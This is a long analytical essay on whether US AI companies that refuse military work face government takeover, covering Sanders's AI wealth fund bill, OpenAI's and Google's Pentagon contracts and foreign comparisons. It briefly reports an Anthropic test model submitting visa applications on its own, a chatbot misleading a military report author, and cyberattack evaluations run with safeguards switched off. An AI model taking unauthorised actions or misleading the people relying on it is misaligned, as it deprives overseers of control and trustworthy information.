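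An invented example shows why the oil price matters. A foreign company earns $10 billion a year from an oilfield and pays $4 billion of it in tax. The government would run the field less well and earn $7 billion, so seizing it would bring in an extra $3 billion a year. If the oil price collapses, the company earns only $2 billion and pays $0.8 billion in tax. The government could earn $1.4 billion, so the gain from seizure falls to $0.6 billion. In this example, seizure also costs the country $1.5 billion a year by losing the company's expertise and scaring off other investors. The country therefore gains $1.5 billion a year from seizure when the price is high and loses $0.9 billion when it is low, although the government runs the field less well in both cases.

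American AI companies match this picture in one respect but differ in most others. Their revenue is growing very fast, and so is the government's temptation to claim a share. But their owners are largely domestic investors who vote, lobby and sue, and courts and Congress can stop a president. The bargain also hasn't become obsolete. A mine yields ore for decades, while a frontier model soon falls behind unless the company spends heavily on the next one. The government still needs the people who build these models, at least until AI can do most of that work itself.

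Vernon's account fits American data centres abroad much better. Once a company has put billions of dollars' worth of buildings and chips in another country, the host government can start revising the terms, though it would still depend on American or Chinese firms for new chips and often for models.

Stephen Kobrin counted expropriations in developing countries and found that they peaked in the mid-1970s and then fell sharply. One explanation is that governments learned to get what they wanted through taxes and regulation. That supports the view that AI companies should expect government controls well before state ownership.

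This research is mainly about revenue, so it can't rule out a seizure for military reasons. But the trigger it identifies, high profits, fits Karp's June 2026 warning about resentment of AI wealth better than his March warning about refusing the armed forces.

### China: control without buying the company

The Chinese government has tried to remove the boundary between civilian companies and the military, on which the American dispute depends. Under a policy called military-civil fusion, which Xi Jinping made a national strategy in the mid-2010s, civilian companies, universities and the armed forces are supposed to share technology. A 2017 law also requires organisations to support state intelligence work.

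A state rarely needs to own much of a technology company to influence it. In April 2021 a state-backed fund took 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. Such holdings, called special management shares, work much like a golden share. The fund's director can see the company's plans before they become public and object to them, while private investors keep paying for research.

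In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, publicly criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. Within days the authorities had halted the stock market listing of his finance company, Ant Group, which would have been the largest ever. Ma later gave up control of Ant. The state didn't nationalise the company, and Ma hadn't refused to help the army, but other founders could take the episode as a warning against openly criticising the state.

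A Chinese AI company that objected to a military use would have no independent court to protect it and strong reasons to keep the disagreement private. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the lack of public disputes whether Chinese companies cooperate willingly, stall or quietly negotiate exceptions.

### France: a willing national supplier

The French company Mistral makes capable AI models, though not the world's strongest. In January 2026 the armed forces ministry announced an agreement that gives the French forces and several public research bodies access to Mistral's models and services. The models run on infrastructure under French control. Mistral also publishes the weights of some of its models, so the ministry could keep using those if the company withdrew.

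On paper, the French government can compel far more than a US president can. A 2023 law widened its power to requisition people, goods and services when it faces a serious threat to national security. France also has a history of state ownership. In 2017 it temporarily nationalised the shipyard at Saint-Nazaire to keep an Italian company from gaining control. With Mistral, it has needed only a contract. Mistral sells itself as Europe's alternative to American suppliers, which makes the state an attractive customer, though a demanding one. A public investment bank also owns shares in Mistral.

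Mistral and the ministry may get along largely because Mistral trails its American rivals and needs the ministry's business more than Anthropic needed the Pentagon's. If Mistral led the world in AI and its staff objected to a French military operation, the 2023 law might start to matter.

### Britain: no company to nationalise

Britain has nationalised companies for defence reasons more recently than most countries. In 2021 the Ministry of Defence bought the steel company Sheffield Forgemasters, and in 2024 it bought a factory in County Durham that makes specialised chips for military equipment. In April 2025 Parliament passed a law in a single day that let ministers direct British Steel, because its Chinese owner was about to shut down the blast furnaces. In each case the government feared that a supplier would close or decay, and none of the companies had objected to how the forces used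 its products.

The British government can't do the same with frontier AI, because the companies it relies on are American. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its owner is in California, and ministers who seized the London offices would not gain control of Google's computing network. Woodward and Rogoyski call countries in this position "dependent states". They note that the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power for frontier AI. They think Britain can gain some independence by controlling where models run and what data they handle, but can't train models at the pace of the leaders.

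Their fallback is to keep downloadable models on British computers, but the best of these now come mostly from Chinese companies and perform less well than the leading American models. In tests that the British and American governments published in July 2026, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a corporate network. The leading American models averaged 28.5, though the testers had switched off their safeguards.

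British forces face two possible refusals. An American supplier could refuse to let them use its model for a particular purpose, and Washington could cut off the supplier, as it briefly did in June 2026. Britain can negotiate guarantees against both, but it can't threaten to take over the company.

### How American the dilemma is

Every state that relies on AI wants to be sure that nobody can withdraw it, but the choice Karp described arises only where the government can coerce a leading private company and the company is free to refuse in public. For now, only the United States meets both conditions. China's government can coerce its companies, but they can't safely refuse, and Britain has no leading developer of its own. The same choice could arise in France if Mistral caught up with the leading companies.

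American companies can refuse foreign armies with little fear of takeover. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some services it was selling to Israel's defence ministry, after The Guardian reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Israel could complain or move its data to another supplier, but it had no way to nationalise Microsoft.

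## Job losses, public ownership and who is calling for nationalisation

The argument's second premise holds only if both job losses and AI companies' refusals of military work turn politicians and voters towards takeover. If it is right, we would expect people who want the state to own AI companies to complain about both.

Technology companies had laid off roughly 117,000 people in 2026 by early June, nearly as many as in all of 2025, Fore reported. Meta, Snap and Block named AI as a factor. Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir with Karp, thinks many firms that hired too many people in 2021–2023 are using AI as an excuse for layoffs. But politicians respond to what voters believe about AI and jobs, and several began talking about public ownership in June.

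### Sanders's bill

Senator Bernie Sanders has made the most detailed proposal. In a Senate speech on 1 June, he argued that AI companies had built their models from everyone's books, songs, code and online posts without asking or paying (Sanders, *American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, 2026). He said the public should therefore own a share of the result, much as Alaskans get a yearly payment from a fund built on their state's oil. He introduced the bill, S. 4825, on 18 June (U.S. Senate, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, 2026).

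Sanders calls his proposal a one-time 50% tax, which companies would pay in stock. Under the U.S. Senate text, a company would issue enough new shares to give the Treasury half of the total. A company with 100 million shares would create another 100 million and give them to the Treasury. Existing owners would keep all their shares, but each share would be worth about half as much. The Treasury would also get half of every class of share, including any with extra votes that founders use to keep control. "One-time" is slightly misleading, because a company that later issued shares, for example to pay its staff, would owe the Treasury matching ones.

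The bill applies to firms that take in more than $200 million a year from:

- AI data centres;
- chips and other hardware for AI;
- large AI models;
- advanced robots.

It would therefore cover chipmakers such as Nvidia as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. A company with other businesses, such as Google, would have 90 days to split off its AI business, and the Treasury would take half of the AI business only. That is a very short time for a company that uses AI throughout its products.

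Seven commissioners would vote the government's shares and choose as many directors as those shares allowed. The president would pick the commissioners from lists drawn up by the leaders of the House and Senate, and no more than four could come from one party. The commissioners would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even at the other shareholders' expense.

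National defence is not one of those goals, though one commissioner would represent "public safety or national security interests". The bill would not force a company to accept the Pentagon's terms, and a commission that cared about privacy could vote to keep limits like Anthropic's. But a party that held the White House and both houses of Congress could choose four of the seven commissioners, and they might side with the Pentagon.

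The financial promises are less convincing. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders proposed paying out 5% of the fund each year, which is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for everyone in America. But Sanders told reporters that the fund would not sell shares and the money would come from company dividends, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Because the government would get only half of any dividend, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year to raise that much. Sanders acknowledged that many of them make no profit, so the first cheques would probably be much smaller.

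In June, Roll Call described the bill as unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. The Senate sent it to the Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it, and BillTrack50 (2026) showed no further action by mid-August. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and Sanders would have to reintroduce it.

### Trump's partnership and OpenAI's fund

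Four days after Sanders's speech, Trump told reporters on Air Force One that he was considering something that "almost becomes a partnership with the American public". AI companies were about to sell shares to the public for the first time, and he thought so much money was involved that "pieces could be given to the American public". He also hoped that if people benefited from AI, "they're gonna like it better", according to Axios' *Trump* (2026).

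Trump said he had spoken to all the companies. Four people told the Washington Examiner that this claim surprised some of the leading ones (*Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk*, 2026). OpenAI had less reason to be surprised, because Altman had first pitched the idea to Trump in early 2025. *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026) cites a report by the news site NOTUS that the talks were about companies giving up shares voluntarily, with the returns going to public purposes such as payments to households.

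OpenAI had published its own version in April 2026, in "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age". The plan proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen "a stake in AI-driven economic growth", including people who own no shares. ARY News' *Trump administration explores taking an equity stake in OpenAI* (2026), citing CNBC, reported that some of the government's OpenAI shares might go into such a fund, which would pay the proceeds directly to citizens. Axios reported that people in the industry had discussed stakes of 1–5%. In July the press reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5% stake (Abdullahi, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, 2026). Altman wanted the other leading AI companies to contribute similar stakes.

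OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion this autumn, according to CoinGape, so a 5% stake would be worth $70 billion. If a fund holding that stake paid out 5% of its value each year, as Sanders's proposed fund would, every American would get about $10 a year.

Sanders also wants the power to "say no" to the companies, which OpenAI's proposal does not give the public. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI*, he told NPR that Altman "was not enthusiastic" about his plan when they met. Yet his bill names OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk as supporters of an AI wealth fund. That is accurate for OpenAI and Anthropic, which had suggested national funds with stakes in AI, although neither had proposed giving up a half stake in itself. Musk had only said that the government should send people cheques, which doesn't require it to own anything.

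Trump has repeatedly raised the idea without acting on it. He ordered a plan for a national wealth fund in February 2025, but no fund existed by June 2026, according to Columbia Gorge News. Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026) reports that in late November he said it was "probably not too late" for the government to own part of Nvidia. Nvidia had not refused the military anything, and Trump has called the company critical to the country's technology and economy.

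The day before that report, Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, less than two weeks after dismissing him. The White House had allegedly lobbied intensely for his return. If so, Trump influenced who runs the company without owning any of it.

### Ackerman's call for confiscation

Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist, wants much more than Sanders does. In a column for the news site Zeteo on 30 October 2026, he called for the state to nationalise the AI companies. Many readers thought he was proposing a bailout, partly because France had paid owners large sums when it nationalised companies in the 1980s. Ackerman corrected them three days later in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), writing that the owners "should get nothing, and consider themselves lucky to get it".

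His reasons include white-collar job losses, a financial bubble that he thinks endangers the economy, and fear of the technology itself. He quotes an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He argues that people outside the companies can't tell whether such forecasts are sincere or a sales pitch, and that either would be a reason not to leave the owners in charge.

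Some of Ackerman's evidence is unfair. Anthropic has promoted a draft law that would let regulators block a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Ackerman reads this as permission to harm up to 50. But a threshold for blocking a model doesn't make smaller harms legal.

His legal plan also has a major flaw. He thinks the Defense Production Act could be "the lever of victory", but the Act no longer includes a power to seize property, and the Constitution bars the government from taking the companies without paying for them.

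Still, Ackerman's column matters for premise 2 because he holds military cooperation against the companies. He describes the AI industry as "a deeply dangerous enterprise that is embedding itself within the Security State". By that reasoning, OpenAI strengthened the case for taking it over when it signed the Pentagon's terms.

He is one writer, and he admits the subject is outside his usual field. But distrust of military contractors is common on the American left, so other supporters of public ownership may share his objection. The objection is also awkward for him, because a seized company would belong to the state whose security agencies he distrusts.

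### The case against public ownership

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, opposes Sanders's plan but thinks the companies brought it on themselves. In a post on X on 5 June, he blamed chief executives who had advertised AI's dangers without explaining its benefits, and wrote that he "could almost support the Sanders proposal as a stupidity tax". He named Altman and Amodei, who by then had begun to retract their predictions of mass job losses.

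This is close to Karp's complaint in June about executives who boast of replacing staff, and it applies to more than jobs. An executive who compares AI to nuclear weapons, as Amodei has done, gives the state a reason to treat them alike. Sacks's explanation doesn't depend on anyone having refused military work.

He opposes public ownership because he fears a "corporate-government fusion" and officials who could use AI to watch citizens, rewrite history and make benefits depend on approved behaviour. He told conservatives that the next Democratic administration could use their own rules against them, according to The Next Web. Anthropic had a similar worry about surveillance, but over a contract rather than public ownership.

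Adam Thierer makes the free-market case against nationalisation in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026). He calls outright government ownership "hard" nationalisation and equity stakes or profit-sharing "soft" nationalisation, a term Convergence Analysis used differently. He argues that both rest on the belief that AI is too important to leave to competition. In his view, when the government owns part of an AI company, officials have to decide which firms and technical approaches to support, and they will often choose badly. He prefers to address AI's harms through broad taxes and general regulations.

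That argument is stronger against the 50% stake Sanders proposes than against the small stakes that OpenAI and Trump have discussed. A government with 5% of OpenAI and no board seat would have little formal say over its research. But it would profit when OpenAI did well, so it might favour OpenAI over rivals in which it owned nothing.

The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, raised a narrower objection to Sanders's bill. American antitrust law bars the same person from being a director of two competing companies, because shared directors make collusion easier. Under the bill, the government would have directors at every large AI company, all pursuing the same goals. Sanders included a ban on coordinating competitors, but it is hard to see how anyone would enforce it when the directors have identical instructions.

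Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, opposed government stakes in AI companies six months after the ban on Anthropic. "We don't want government to get in the middle," he said, according to BOL News. His position suggests that a company's refusal to cooperate with the military does not necessarily make officials want public ownership. He warned against leaving too much power with a few AI executives, but thought existing laws could deal with that. He later threatened export controls, which would hurt uncooperative companies without requiring the government to run them.

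### The reasons people give

The table sorts the reasons that the four main supporters of some form of public ownership have given.

| | Jobs | Wealth | Safety | Military need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders | AI threatens workers' jobs | The public's work made AI possible, so the public should profit | The public needs the power to stop harmful AI | None given |
| Trump | Payments could ease economic fears | Ordinary people should share in very large gains | None given | Wants to stay ahead of China, but not specifically in weapons |
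| OpenAI | AI will disrupt work | Every citizen should have a stake in the growth | None given for the fund | None given |
| Ackerman | AI will destroy white-collar jobs | The owners have inflated a dangerous bubble | AI might kill everyone, and the owners can't be trusted | None; he objects to the companies' ties with the security agencies |

None of the four cites a company's refusal of military work as a reason for public ownership. Trump had the best opportunity to make that argument, but he responded to Anthropic's refusal with a boycott. When he later discussed buying stakes in AI companies, he talked about money and public opinion.

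Four examples can't show what everyone who wants nationalisation thinks. Thierer's list of such people includes "national security hawks", and some of them may well have Anthropic in mind. But if they think AI is too powerful to leave in private hands, that reason applies as much to a company that cooperates as to one that refuses. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the Pentagon's needs when he demanded 51% of Pure Lithium, yet the battery company had not refused to sell.

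The timing doesn't support premise 2 either. Altman took the idea of a government stake to Trump about a year before the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. Thierer dates the first wave of extreme proposals, including nationalisation, to the months after ChatGPT came out in 2022. He links the latest wave to Anthropic's warning that its Mythos model was too powerful to release immediately. That warning seems to have alarmed people more than the refusal to serve did.

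People mention Anthropic's refusal mostly when advising companies to cooperate. Karp used it in March to tell executives what would happen to them, and Ben Thompson and Noah Smith made related arguments for giving way to the state. The refusal may still influence politicians who don't mention it, but they had little reason to hide that influence, since the administration was already publicly attacking Anthropic for refusing.

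### What the polls measure

Public ownership of AI companies is popular, at least when pollsters describe it as shares in a fund. Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, reported on 12 July that 69% supported making AI companies give half their stock to a public wealth fund. The People's Policy Project, a left-wing think tank, cites a June survey by Verasight in which Sanders's proposal was popular across the political spectrum.

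People can support that for the payments without wanting officials to run the companies. A September poll of Democratic voters by the Center for Strategic Politics asked about "public ownership and operation", which is closer to full nationalisation. In People's Policy Project's *Popularist Public Ownership* (2026), the advocate who commissioned the poll reported large majorities for healthcare and the electricity grid, and a slight majority for railways. For AI he claimed only that far more people were in favour than against, which suggests that many were unsure. Since a sympathetic sponsor polling only Democrats did not report a clear majority, the country as a whole probably doesn't yet support the state running AI companies.

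The parties agree more about regulation. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters, taken on 15–18 May with a margin of error of three points. In it, 80% of voters, including 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans, said AI rules should put protecting the public interest first, while 19% chose promoting innovation. But slightly more voters said the technology industry should have "a great deal" of responsibility for AI (54%) than said the federal government should (51%), so voters who want safeguards don't necessarily want the government to own the companies.

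These results don't show what voters think of a company that turns the military down. To test Karp's claim, a pollster could tell half of a sample that an AI company had refused to give the armed forces unlimited use of its model, tell the other half that it had agreed, and then ask both halves the same question about government ownership. If Karp is right, the first half should be more in favour. Ackerman's reasoning suggests that the refusal would make at least some Democrats less in favour, so the two effects could cancel out in a national average.

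The nearest precedent is the wartime seizure of Montgomery Ward, which most Americans told Gallup was a mistake even though the company had defied the government. But a retailer is a poor comparison for a weapons supplier, and voters might judge an AI company more harshly if soldiers had died for lack of its model.

### Have left and right converged?

Karp predicted that left and right would converge on nationalisation, and in June 2026 they seemed to have done so. Trump said that his voters' economic views and Sanders's "aren't that far apart", according to Fortune (2026). The Next Web described a socialist senator, a Republican president and a defence contractor's chief executive as agreeing that public ownership was likely.

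Sanders and Trump agree that ordinary people should get money from AI, but they disagree about government control, which is the difference between owning shares in a company and taking it over. Sanders wants enough votes to slow AI down or block a product. Trump has promised never to stifle AI, and his model for these stakes is the Intel deal, which gave the government little control. Much of the right, including Sacks, Thierer and Michael, opposes even stakes with little control.

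Karp's two grievances also still come mainly from opposite political sides. The administration and its supporters were the main critics of Anthropic's refusal, and their anger led to a boycott. The demand for control of the companies came mainly from the left, where people complain about jobs, wealth and unaccountable power and may hold a military contract against a company. Signing one could therefore win over some Republicans while giving people like Ackerman another reason to want the company seized.

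Karp gave his forecast two years to come true, and opinion could change quickly if unemployment rose. So far the convergence has produced little in Congress. In mid-August, BillTrack50 still listed Sanders as the only sponsor of his bill.

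## Does cooperation protect a company from state control?

The argument's fourth premise is that cooperation prevents takeover. Signing the Pentagon's terms might satisfy officials even if it doesn't make an AI company more popular with voters. The US government hasn't taken over any frontier AI company, cooperative or not, so the events of 2026 can't settle whether the premise is true. They do show what cooperating companies got for signing and how much control the state claimed over them afterwards.

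### What OpenAI signed

OpenAI reached its agreement on 27 February, the day Trump and Hegseth acted against Anthropic. It had previously stayed off classified networks because, it said, its safeguards weren't ready. The blogger thezvi, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, thought OpenAI had been happy to leave the burden of classified work to Anthropic.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines. Two, which are close to Anthropic's, rule out mass surveillance of Americans and directing autonomous weapons. The third rules out high-stakes automated decisions, such as a "social credit" system that scores citizens. But the contract lets the Department use the models for "all lawful purposes", and the clauses OpenAI published are narrower than its red lines. One bars the models from directing autonomous weapons on their own only where "law, regulation, or Department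 policy requires human control", so it wouldn't stop a weapon from firing without a human decision if the Department's policy allowed that.

OpenAI answers that its models run only in the cloud, while a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. This is a good argument about a drone with no network connection, but a weaker one about a weapon that can send pictures to a data centre and receive instructions back. Such a link would be slow, however, and an enemy could jam it.

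OpenAI also says that its contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", so that later changes wouldn't loosen its limits. In the published clauses, only the Department's directive on autonomous weapons has a date that clearly fixes the version. The clauses cite the surveillance laws by the year Congress passed them, which leaves unclear whether later amendments count.

On 2 March, after a public backlash, OpenAI announced changes to the deal. Altman conceded that the company had rushed, and that it had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". The new wording extends the ban on surveillance to personal data that the government buys from companies. The Department also agreed that the National Security Agency and its other intelligence agencies couldn't use the service without a new contract.

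On paper, this covers much of what Amodei had feared, although Tillipman's objection to the word "intentionally" still applies. This is also the best evidence that cooperation brings some benefit, because the Pentagon had reportedly fought Anthropic over the analysis of bulk data a few days earlier. But while OpenAI got a better contract, the state did not promise to leave the company alone.

OpenAI gave two reasons for signing. It thought the military needed strong models because its adversaries were adopting AI, and it wanted to "de-escalate things" between the Department and the AI companies. It asked the government to offer every company the same terms and to settle with Anthropic, and it opposed the supply chain risk designation. Hegseth signed the designation three days later, so the deal didn't calm the dispute. Futurism reported that Kevin Roose, co-host of the podcast Hard Fork,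 worried that the industry was living through "an early dress rehearsal" for nationalisation.

### Google and the suppliers that followed

Google amended its existing contract on 27 April to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) noted that work on such networks includes mission planning and weapons targeting. The contract is classified, so most public information about it comes from unnamed sources.

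Google's deal with the Pentagon reportedly sets weaker limits than OpenAI's. The two sides agreed that Gemini shouldn't be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", according to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*. But Google reportedly can't veto what the government does. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported that Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, whereas OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its own.

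OpenAI had hoped its terms would become available to everybody, but it couldn't make other companies insist on them. Two months later the Pentagon had a supplier that asked for less, which gives it a strong argument for refusing the next company that asks for as much as OpenAI did.

Google said it was proud to belong to a "broad consortium" of AI and cloud companies that support national security, in a statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). The consortium grew quickly. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements for classified networks with companies including Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Reflection AI, a start-up that builds downloadable models. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, had just said it was a priority to avoid depending on a single vendor.

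In February of that year, Google did withdraw from a $100 million Pentagon prize contest to build drone swarms that obey spoken commands, following an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware. There are no reports that anyone punished the company for this. The Pentagon seems to have objected far more to Anthropic selling a product with conditions attached than to Google declining to build one.

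### Staff who wanted the companies to refuse together

Employees of Google and OpenAI had tried to stop their companies from signing separately. In the days before Hegseth's deadline of 27 February, they published an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*. They accused the Pentagon of making each company afraid that another would give in, and urged their leaders to stand together behind Anthropic's two limits. More than 300 people at Google and more than 60 at OpenAI had signed by 27 February, and hundreds more signed within days.

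OpenAI announced its deal that night, but some staff kept supporting Anthropic. On 9 March more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a court brief on Anthropic's side, signing as individuals. They argued that if the Pentagon disliked Anthropic's terms, it could have cancelled the contract and bought from another leading company. They also feared that the punishment would discourage people in the industry from discussing AI's risks openly.

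In April 2026 more than 560 Google employees wrote to Sundar Pichai asking him to refuse classified military work. News of Google's classified deal with the Pentagon broke within hours, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. In 2018, when the company was less than half the size, nearly 4,000 people signed the letter about Project Maven, and management gave way. The 2026 protest was much smaller, and Google's managers may also have believed that resisting the Pentagon had become more dangerous.

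Cooperation hurt OpenAI in other ways. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its work on robotics hardware, resigned in March over the Pentagon deal. Many users deleted ChatGPT, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's American app chart the weekend after the government banned it. These losses don't seem to have done OpenAI lasting harm, since its revenue kept growing, but a company with fewer customers or less loyal researchers might suffer more.

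A supplier without a veto can also share the blame for a disaster. Reason, citing CNN, reported that someone at US Special Operations Command used a chatbot to write a report that a Chinese ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. The military nearly attacked the ship before it realised the chatbot had misled the author. If it had attacked, the chatbot's maker would have had to explain itself, whatever the contract said about responsibility.

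### How the government treats its most cooperative suppliers

The experience of arms manufacturers suggests that accepting the military's terms doesn't protect a company from state control. They build what the Pentagon orders and don't ask for a say in how it uses the weapons. Yet on 7 January 2026, two days before Hegseth signed his AI strategy, Trump signed Executive Order 14372 against contractors that he thought put their shareholders ahead of soldiers.

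The order, *Prioritizing the Warfighter in Defense Contracting* (Federal Register, 2026), restricts what contractors may do with their profits. Its opening section forbids large underperforming contractors to pay dividends or buy back shares, "effective immediately". Under a slower process set out in the sections that follow, Hegseth has to identify contractors that paid money out to shareholders while performing badly, investing too little or giving government work too low a priority. A contractor gets a notice and 15 days to negotiate or offer a recovery plan approved by its board. If the plan doesn't satisfy Hegseth, he may use the Defense Production Act and the ordinary remedies in defence contracts.

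The order also gave Hegseth 60 days to start putting new clauses in every future defence contract. The clauses bar payouts while he judges a company's performance to be poor, and link executives' bonuses to delivery and production. If he finds that a company has fallen short, he can require it to freeze executives' basic salaries, apart from rises for inflation.

The law firm Pillsbury pointed out that Hegseth has broad discretion to decide who is underperforming. Reed Smith, another law firm, noted that the order does not define its key terms and warned that it might discourage some companies from working with the Pentagon at all.

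The order shows that the state may demand more from a company that has already accepted its terms. It doesn't show that the state punishes obedience, because the arms manufacturers' offence was slow delivery, not refusal. A company that signs an "any lawful use" contract can still disappoint the Pentagon by delivering new models late or giving commercial customers more computing power.

An AI company could even become subject to the order by signing a defense contract. The new clauses are meant for contracts with "any new or existing defense contractor". It is unclear whether that includes the flexible "other transaction" agreements that the AI companies reportedly have, or whether a clause would bind a supplier's parent company. If it did, Google's parent, Alphabet, would have far more at stake than Google's contract is worth. Alphabet spent about $62 billion on share buybacks in 2024, roughly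 300 times the $200 million ceiling on Google's 2025 Pentagon contract.

Still, the arms industry gives premise 4 some support. Its biggest companies have stayed in private hands since the Second World War. When Lockheed was close to bankruptcy in 1971, Congress guaranteed $250 million of its loans and left it with its shareholders. That fits the idea that cooperation prevents takeover, but most companies that never supplied the military have stayed in private hands too. Smith & Wesson was an eager supplier, and the government still seized it in 1918.

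### Government stakes in willing suppliers

The government has been buying shares in companies that work closely with the military. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to put $400 million into MP Materials, which mines and processes rare earths, the metals used in powerful magnets for missiles and fighter jets. The deal made the Pentagon the company's largest shareholder, with a potential stake of about 15%. The Pentagon also guaranteed a minimum price for some of the company's output. In January 2026 it agreed to invest $1 billion in L3Harris's missile business, through securities that would convert to shares when the business went public.

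Both companies wanted the money, and neither had defied the Pentagon. In August 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said on CNBC that Pentagon leaders were considering stakes in the big arms manufacturers too. He described Lockheed Martin, which gets most of its revenue from the US government, as "basically an arm of the US government".

Lutnick's reasoning counts against Karp's advice, because it treats a company's closeness to the state as a reason for the state to own part of it. But these investments give the government little power over management and fall far short of a takeover.

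AI companies get most of their revenue from outside the Pentagon, so they don't depend on it the way Lockheed does. That could change for smaller companies. The investor Clayton Williams, quoted in Reason, said the drone companies he knew five years earlier were trying to sell delivery drones to Walmart, but now "90 percent of their revenue is from the military".

Serving the military well could also lead to more state control, because the military may come to depend on the company. Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, say that the military mostly rents its AI and so has limited power to oversee it. They complain that taxpayers helped pay for Palantir's Maven Smart System but that Palantir owns it. They want the government to rebuild its ability to develop and maintain key parts of its AI systems, starting with the data. This isn't nationalisation, since the government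 would still buy commercial technology, but Palantir is the supplier with the most to lose.

Some of their evidence that the Pentagon still struggles to replace Claude comes from news reports in March, six months before the Department said it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

Thomas Wright of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, thought the Anthropic dispute would make technology companies more wary of working with the government. He told GZERO Media that if a company takes a wrong step, officials could partly nationalise it or "burn it to the ground" with a supply chain risk designation. Anthropic was the first frontier company on classified networks, and before the quarrel it had cooperated with the Pentagon more than any rival. A company that had never sold to the military would have had no contract for the Pentagon to cancel, and the Pentagon would have had much less reason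 to want anything from it.

### Oversight that covers every company

The White House's newer forms of AI oversight apply to companies that signed the Pentagon's terms as well as to Anthropic. One example is Trump's June order on reviewing powerful models before release, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed (Fortune, 2026). Google, Microsoft and xAI had also agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test early versions of their models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

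On 29 September the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the four kinds of control they promised:

- controls to monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use;
- an internal team to check that those controls work;
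- an independent external auditor;
- an independent committee of the board that receives all the reports.

The six companies that signed the accord are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Amodei signed alongside Google and OpenAI four days after the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation of Anthropic. Karp attended the event but didn't sign, and neither did Satya Nadella of Microsoft, a large military supplier, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Whether a company had signed the Pentagon's terms didn't determine whether it signed the accord.

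The accord is voluntary, and audit results go to the company's own board. The accord could become stricter, because the signatories agreed that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Officials are also setting deadlines, and on 3 December the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*).

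Trump also set up a "Super Intelligence Force" in October to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Emil Michael, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reported that the group would look for ways to strengthen the federal response to AI incidents under existing powers. The group adopted its charter on 15 October and has until 12 February 2027 to work out how the government should handle AI.

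The group hasn't proposed new rules. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports, however, that the group's leaders warned "all SI companies" that they wouldn't tolerate late notice of incidents or a failure to take responsibility. The group's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Michael is building the system through which every AI company will report hacks, jailbreaks and other incidents. OpenAI will have to use it too, although it gave Michael the contract he wanted.

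The Justice Department has its own AI task force, which works with Trump's group. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the task force will coordinate criminal and civil cases, including those against companies that misuse AI. The task force's instructions don't exempt defence suppliers.

A fair objection is that nobody promised military suppliers an exemption from safety rules. Karp warned about the state taking over companies, and none of these measures comes close to that. The differences in treatment are clearer in the measures that can hurt a company.

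| In 2026 | Anthropic, which refused the Pentagon's terms | Companies that accepted them |
|---|---|---|
| Defence contracts | Excluded as a supply chain risk | Google, OpenAI and xAI gained classified work |
| Limits on releasing models | The government ordered it to block foreign access to two models | The White House asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to approved partners |
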